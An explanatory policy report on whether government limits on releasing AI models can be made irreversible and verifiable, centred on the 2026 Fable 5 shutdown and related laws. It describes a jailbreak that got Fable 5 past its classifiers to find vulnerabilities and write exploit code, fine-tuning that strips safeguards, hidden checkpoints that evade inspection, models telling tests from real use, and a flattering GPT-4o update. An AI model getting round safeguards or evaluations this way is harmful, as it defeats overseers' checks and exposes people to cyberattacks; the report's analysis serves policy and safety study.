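# Whether government limits on the release of AI models can be made irreversible and verified

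## What a release constraint is, and what "irreversible" and "verified" would mean

A release constraint is a government requirement that limits whether, to whom or in what form a company may release an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. That October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Hacking was the main worry in both cases, because the strongest models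 can find software flaws that attackers can use to break in.

A government order limiting the release of an AI model can fail in two ways. Someone may restore what the government wanted removed, or people outside the company may be unable to tell whether it obeyed. Diplomats who work on nuclear disarmament face both problems, so they want each step to be "irreversible" and "verifiable". Neither word has an obvious meaning for software.

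### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

During training, computers run an AI model of this kind over huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model or alter it.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer chooses, and users send it requests over the internet. Anthropic's Claude works this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights,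 data and code are all freely available. At one of the middle levels, customers of a hosted model can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to everyday uses such as legal drafting or to a minority language, but it is also a common way to remove a model's protections.

Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on its form, as two OpenAI models show. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million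 times a month. Websites that host such files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can usually find a copy elsewhere.

### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is something a model can do when a competent user tries to get it to, whether or not it normally refuses. A safeguard is a measure that stops users from reaching a capability the model still has. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

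*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Fable 5 performed cybersecurity tasks that the guardrails should have prevented. Anthropic answered that other models on the market could do the same things. Whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous, it worked because Fable 5 still had the abilities that the guardrails were meant to block.

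Capability removal means training a model so that it lacks an ability, which leaves a jailbreak nothing to unlock. To a user, this model can look identical to one that has the ability but refuses to use it, because neither will write an attack program when asked.

### Four kinds of constraint

Blocking a release is the bluntest option. The June order did this indirectly, through export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome a licensing regime because the government had shown that it could force a model off the market.

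A government can instead limit who gets access. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. NTIA's *Recommendations*, the policy advice of a US Commerce Department agency on open-weight models, describes limits that range from a complete ban on distribution, through a ban on publishing weights but not on hosted use, to "structured access", in which the government sets guidelines for which capabilities a developer offers, in what form and to whom. When it published the advice, the agency thought there was too little evidence either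 to justify restrictions on weights or to rule them out for the future.

A third approach leaves the model on the market and regulates the protections around it. The Commerce Department partly took this approach when it lifted its controls. Under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to report malicious activity.

The most ambitious demand is that the developer remove a capability before release. The nearest example comes from China, where Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba instead withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. The companies made these decisions themselves, under pressure from an export ban that was still in draft. "Reduced" could also mean several things, from removing the capability to making the model refuse more requests.

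| Constraint | Is the capability still in the weights? | What keeps a user from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a release | Yes | The developer keeps the model offline |
| Limiting access | Yes | The developer or the government vets customers |
| Requiring safeguards | Yes | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Requiring capability removal | No, if the removal works | The cost of putting it back |

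### Who could undo a constraint

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to undo a limit. Anyone who holds the weights can do it, and anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model. They can also easily switch off an external filter, and developers around the world have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous. Hosted models are less exposed, but some studies tampered with models using only the fine-tuning services that developers sell to customers. Weights can also leak or be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand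 the most sophisticated attackers.

A developer can easily undo a constraint by going back to an older copy of the model. Companies save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a developer trains a capability out of a finished model, the checkpoints saved before that still have it. OpenAI used an old copy responsibly when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. A company could take the same step to put an unrestricted model back into service, or to keep using it internally, with no research and almost no expense.

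The government can also reverse its own limits. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide nineteen days after the order, once the Commerce Department had changed its position. The Atlantic Council article argues that officials can undo executive measures as easily as they make them, and that only legislation would bind the next administration. Legislation is slower to reverse, but a later legislature can repeal it. Even a treaty can let its parties withdraw. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states have pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) reaffirmed this right.

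A change of policy can bring a capability back the same day if the government has only blocked the model or restricted its users. If the developer has removed the capability and deleted the earlier checkpoints, somebody must also pay to restore it. This is the main attraction of removal for anyone who wants a constraint to outlast the officials who imposed it.

### Irreversibility as a cost

*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a 2011 study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo for the London verification institute VERTIC, proposes a scale of irreversibility based on how costly and difficult a step would be to undo. The study found the dictionary sense, a step that nobody can undo, unsuited to disarmament, because a country that dismantles its last warhead still knows how to build another and probably keeps much of the industry to do it.

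A country ranks near the bottom of their scale if it has dismantled its warheads but kept the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It ranks near the top if it has also disposed of that material, closed or disabled the plants that produce it, and eliminated or converted its missiles and bombers. Past measures have mostly been low on the scale. The disablement work at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, for instance, aimed to delay a restart by about a year. If a new leader decides to rearm one year after disarmament, a plan to scrap the enrichment plants is an obstacle only if it has already been carried out. Cliff and colleagues therefore want the slow technical steps to begin before the last warhead is eliminated. Deleting old checkpoints on the day of an order, rather than at a later review, would follow the same logic.

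For an AI model, the equivalent measure is recovery cost: the data, computing, time and skill needed to restore a removed capability to a stated level. Researchers already compare methods in roughly these terms. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that keeping harmful material out of the training data prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Recovery cost has an upper limit, since nobody would put more into restoring a capability than into training a comparable model from scratch or waiting for someone else to publish one. NTIA calls the time it takes open-weight models to match a new ability in a leading closed model the "policymaking runway". In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at under a year. If an open-weight model with the same ability arrives after one year, a removal that takes two years to reverse delays access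 by only one.

The comparison with warheads fails because models can be copied. Every country that rearms has to make or buy its own bomb material, whereas one capable team can restore an open-weight model's capability and post the result for everyone else to download. The recovery cost should therefore be measured for the most skilled person who is willing to share. An average over likely attackers would be misleading.

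People also disagree about how much irreversibility is desirable. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that disarmed states should keep the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that each would know that cheating would gain it little. The US National Academy of Sciences objected that this would make cheating easier and could set off a rush to rearm in a crisis. Governments that restrict AI have a simpler reason to keep their limits reversible, because the limits may be mistaken. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter taking Anthropic's side on Fable 5, whose disputed abilities Anthropic described as routine for people who defend networks. If the signatories were right, removing the model permanently would have been a mistake that could not be corrected.

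### Three things to verify

Diplomats tend to mention irreversibility and verification together. At the 2010 NPT review conference, the parties committed themselves to "the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency". They also encouraged legally binding arrangements, through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to ensure the irreversible removal of bomb material that nuclear-armed states no longer need. Irreversibility has remained the underdeveloped principle of the three, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* (2024), the report of a meeting of specialists.

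Cliff and colleagues think that pairing irreversibility with verification has caused confusion. Inspectors can confirm that a country did what it said, and they can detect a breach. The fear of detection may deter a government, provided that penalties follow, but inspectors cannot stop a government that is determined to break its commitment. Herzog (2025), in *Layered Verification*, likewise argues that continuous monitoring will not make disarmament irreversible, and also asks for close attention to civilian nuclear programmes. Still, Mayhew (2025) observes that the more irreversible the step that states want, the deeper the verification generally has to go.

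If a government ordered a developer to remove a capability from a model, an inspector would have to establish that the capability is gone, that the released model is the one that passed the test, and that the developer's other activities also comply.

It is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. A model may fail a task only because the tester prompted it badly, so the result depends on the quality of the elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A test of irreversibility must include a serious attempt to restore the capability. OpenAI made such an attempt with its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

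A good result applies only to the weights that the inspector examined. For an open-weight model, the inspector can compare the published file with the tested one. Users of a hosted model see only its answers, and the developer can replace the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did twice with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

The developer's other conduct is probably the hardest part to verify. A company could release a model that really lacks the capability while keeping an old checkpoint, serving an unrestricted version to a few favoured customers, or training a second, undisclosed model. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The IAEA is supposed to check both that a state's declaration is true, which inspectors call correctness, and that it leaves nothing out, which they call completeness. A party with nothing to hide gains from such checks. In the early 1990s, for example, South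 Africa invited the agency to confirm that it had destroyed its small arsenal. But checks on completeness have been weaker. The NPT Review Conference judged in 2010 that the standard inspection agreements had succeeded with declared material but had given only "a limited level of assurance" about undeclared material, so it encouraged states to accept a further protocol with wider access. A hidden checkpoint would probably be harder to find than the enrichment plants and uranium those inspectors were looking for, because it is a computer file.

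## Ordering a hosted model offline: the US action of June 2026

Anthropic's compliance with the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order was much easier to see than the deletion of a checkpoint would have been, because any customer could tell that Fable 5 was gone once Anthropic had switched it off. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) called the order the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

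### One model, two products

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through the Project Glasswing programme.

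Fable 5 was therefore suitable for the public only as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, the company's term for a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, but hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

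### From the first call to the shutdown

By Thursday, June 11, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Nolan notes that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

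On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

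Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They covered Anthropic's foreign employees but left US citizens and permanent residents free to use both models. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

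The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the controls. Officials cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because they knew who would be using it. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. Mythos 5 was again available to a limited set of US organisations, and Anthropic hoped to expand that set in consultation with the government.

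### The licence requirement

Export lawyers call Lutnick's first message an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve these letters. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had gone through no interagency review.

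Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations and lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

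The military-intelligence rule is an odd basis for an order that also shut out Canadian programmers and British hospitals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

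### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law can reach Anthropic's customers only if Anthropic exports something to them, and users of a hosted model receive only its answers.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the controlled item might be. The weights are the clearest case, but they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees with access to them. Those employees might include researchers needed to fix the fault. The model's outputs could also count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and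 did not mention particular outputs.

That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order cut off. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. To use that rule, the government would have to show that answering somebody's prompts "releases" the model. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. In 2016 BIS added a rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power.

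The government's best reply may be distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train a good imitation of a model by asking it enough questions, then access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer executes, with much labor, yet the regulations expressly exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison works only if distillation is similarly laborious, but Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Even so, the risk of systematic copying is a poor justification for an order that barred foreign users from asking even one question.

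On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing among other things that BIS had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether BIS may control access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

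### What Amazon's finding proved

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Sacks, a partner both sides trusted had found the jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said officials would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

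The news site Semafor also reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. A company source told Reuters, in a story that TechCentral carried, that developers had already patched the vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line"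 with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders would ask.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets past them will usually obtain only material of little danger. It calls this buffer a safety margin and says that Amazon's technique got no further. The comparison with weaker models supports that claim, but it cannot show that a more determined attacker would have got no further either. Officials who believed that Mythos 5 was dangerous had reason to worry about any gap in the safeguards around it. A filter that fails to block a low-risk request may still block more dangerous ones, but Amazon's result alone does not settle whether Fable 5's would have.

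Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, tested the models and wrote up the results itself. The government published no comparable analysis. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

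Critics also suspected political motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies might tell the government less about their models if the information could get them shut down.

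### Why the controls came off

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only this known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block methods that nobody has reported yet.

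Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes CAISI's view, it helps explain the withdrawal but makes the original order harder to understand, since CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing the risk, also found the safeguards in place at the time strong.

Lutnick gave only general reasons in his letters. The June 26 letter mentioned "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, while the June 30 announcement referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means that a model reaches users, or is put to uses, that the controls are supposed to prevent. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity,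 and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists a third promise, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases.

These statements do not show which consideration persuaded officials. They may have decided that Amazon's finding was less serious than they had thought, that the new classifier had fixed it, or that Anthropic had become more cooperative. The first explanation would make the shutdown a mistake, while either of the others would make it a success for the government. A regulator would need to know which was right to apply the same test to the next company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

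### A scale for rating jailbreaks

After the episode, Anthropic proposed a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July it published an early version with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

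| What the assessor rates | A high score means |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | One technique works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

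The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then use judgement to raise that level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no quick fix. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. According to Anthropic, weaker models could match Amazon's finding. If so, the finding would have been rated at or near the bottom of the scale.

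Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A government that used the scale would therefore have to reassess its restrictions as rival models improved, since a limit might stop being justified within months.

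The scale would give officials and developers a shared vocabulary, which they lacked on June 12, but someone would still have to do the scoring. The draft comes from companies that sell or host AI models. Its rating depends most heavily on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about that question.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had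 "Mythos-like" capability. An official had already said, after the Anthropic order, that any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. About 20 partners could use the model while CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI's technical staff answered the agency's questions in Washington. The administration then approved a broad release, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Quartz, 2026).

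OpenAI received a request rather than a licence requirement, so the legal doubts about hosted models never arose. An executive order of June 2 had set up a framework for voluntary government review before release, but agencies had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI had also just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited release the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. The informal approach did less damage than the formal order, since OpenAI had no existing GPT-5.6 users to cut off and the government could examine the model while it had few users. But it depended on the company wanting to cooperate. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's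 spread.

### What the order left in place

The shutdown took less than five hours after the letter arrived, because Anthropic could switch the models off centrally. It did not alter the underlying model. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and its American employees could lawfully have gone on using them. The repair, a new classifier, did not change what the underlying model can do either. It stops Fable 5's users from reaching certain abilities, which approved organisations use in Mythos 5. Anthropic could restore public access to those abilities by changing Fable 5's safeguards, with almost no expense or effort.

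Customers could confirm that Fable 5 had disappeared, but they could not check whether a foreign engineer inside Anthropic still had access to it. The terms that replaced the shutdown are even harder for the public to check because, according to Spencer Fane, the details of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. CAISI is in a better position, since Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them.

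Lutnick's final letter reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The government can therefore restore the restriction as quickly as it first imposed it, and Anthropic cannot know what would trigger this.

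## Laws and bills that let a government block, license or withdraw a model

A statute can set criteria in advance, name the official who applies them and give the company a way to appeal, all of which Lutnick's final letter lacked. By December 2026 the European Union had a law of this kind in force. California and New York had passed laws that make developers disclose risks but do not let any official stop a release. Congress was still debating whether to create that power, and China had published a draft under which its most capable models would need an export licence. As far as their terms are public, none of these laws and drafts requires a developer to prove that a capability is gone.

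### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

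Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. If the Commission doubts that a developer is doing so, Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents and then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can ask for the source code and for access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a hosted model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act requires no separate finding of danger for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

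A developer that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems in general, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting back or disabling what users already have. The developer of a hosted model can do both by switching it off, but nobody can recall published weights.

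The duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The procedure favors settlement, since the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests anything and, if the developer offers commitments, can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic's promises ended the American controls in much the same way, though no statute set out the procedure.

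### Two state laws that lost their power to stop a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that complies with the law can still release a model that the state considers dangerous.

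An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after her objections led to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers in New York must report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

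### Proposals in Washington

The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review, so officials have nothing to enforce if a company declines.

In September, Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the leaked terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

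The commerce secretary could also ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). No other American proposal comes as close to demanding proof, but the proof would concern the developer's precautions, so a company could satisfy the secretary with good filters around a model that could still write attack code. President Trump suggested at the time that existing powers were enough. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

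Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators routine access.

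California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess. Anthropic's draft uses them to set the threshold for government intervention, and the word "imminently" makes that threshold much harder to meet. A model that helps somebody through months of laboratory work towards a pathogen might pose no imminent risk on the day of its release. Under the draft, the government would reportedly also need a court order, whereas the Senate negotiators discussed letting it act first and leaving the company to sue. For a company waiting to sell its product, that difference could matter more than the definition of harm.

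Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Blocking training has an advantage over every limit on release, because weights with the dangerous capability are never created. But officials would have to judge the danger of a model that nobody can yet test. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, although a power to block training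 would restrict Anthropic before most of them.

Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress after winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November election, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, and may advance it without her Republican co-author. The new version would widen incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Bills left unfinished by the outgoing Congress expire in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passes, and Democrats alone lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

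### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries, 23 of them for AI. Six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

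The bans cover AI-driven tools for generating malicious code, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. The licence requirement reaches ordinary chatbots. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists three tests for a large model's weights, source code and architecture, and meeting any one of them is enough:

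- training that took at least 10^26 operations;
- at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

JT&N add that key checkpoints count, so a company could not avoid the rule by exporting a copy saved shortly before training ended. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already have at least two trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. The ranking test is vaguer. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, names three leaderboards that the ministries might use, which rank models by different criteria.

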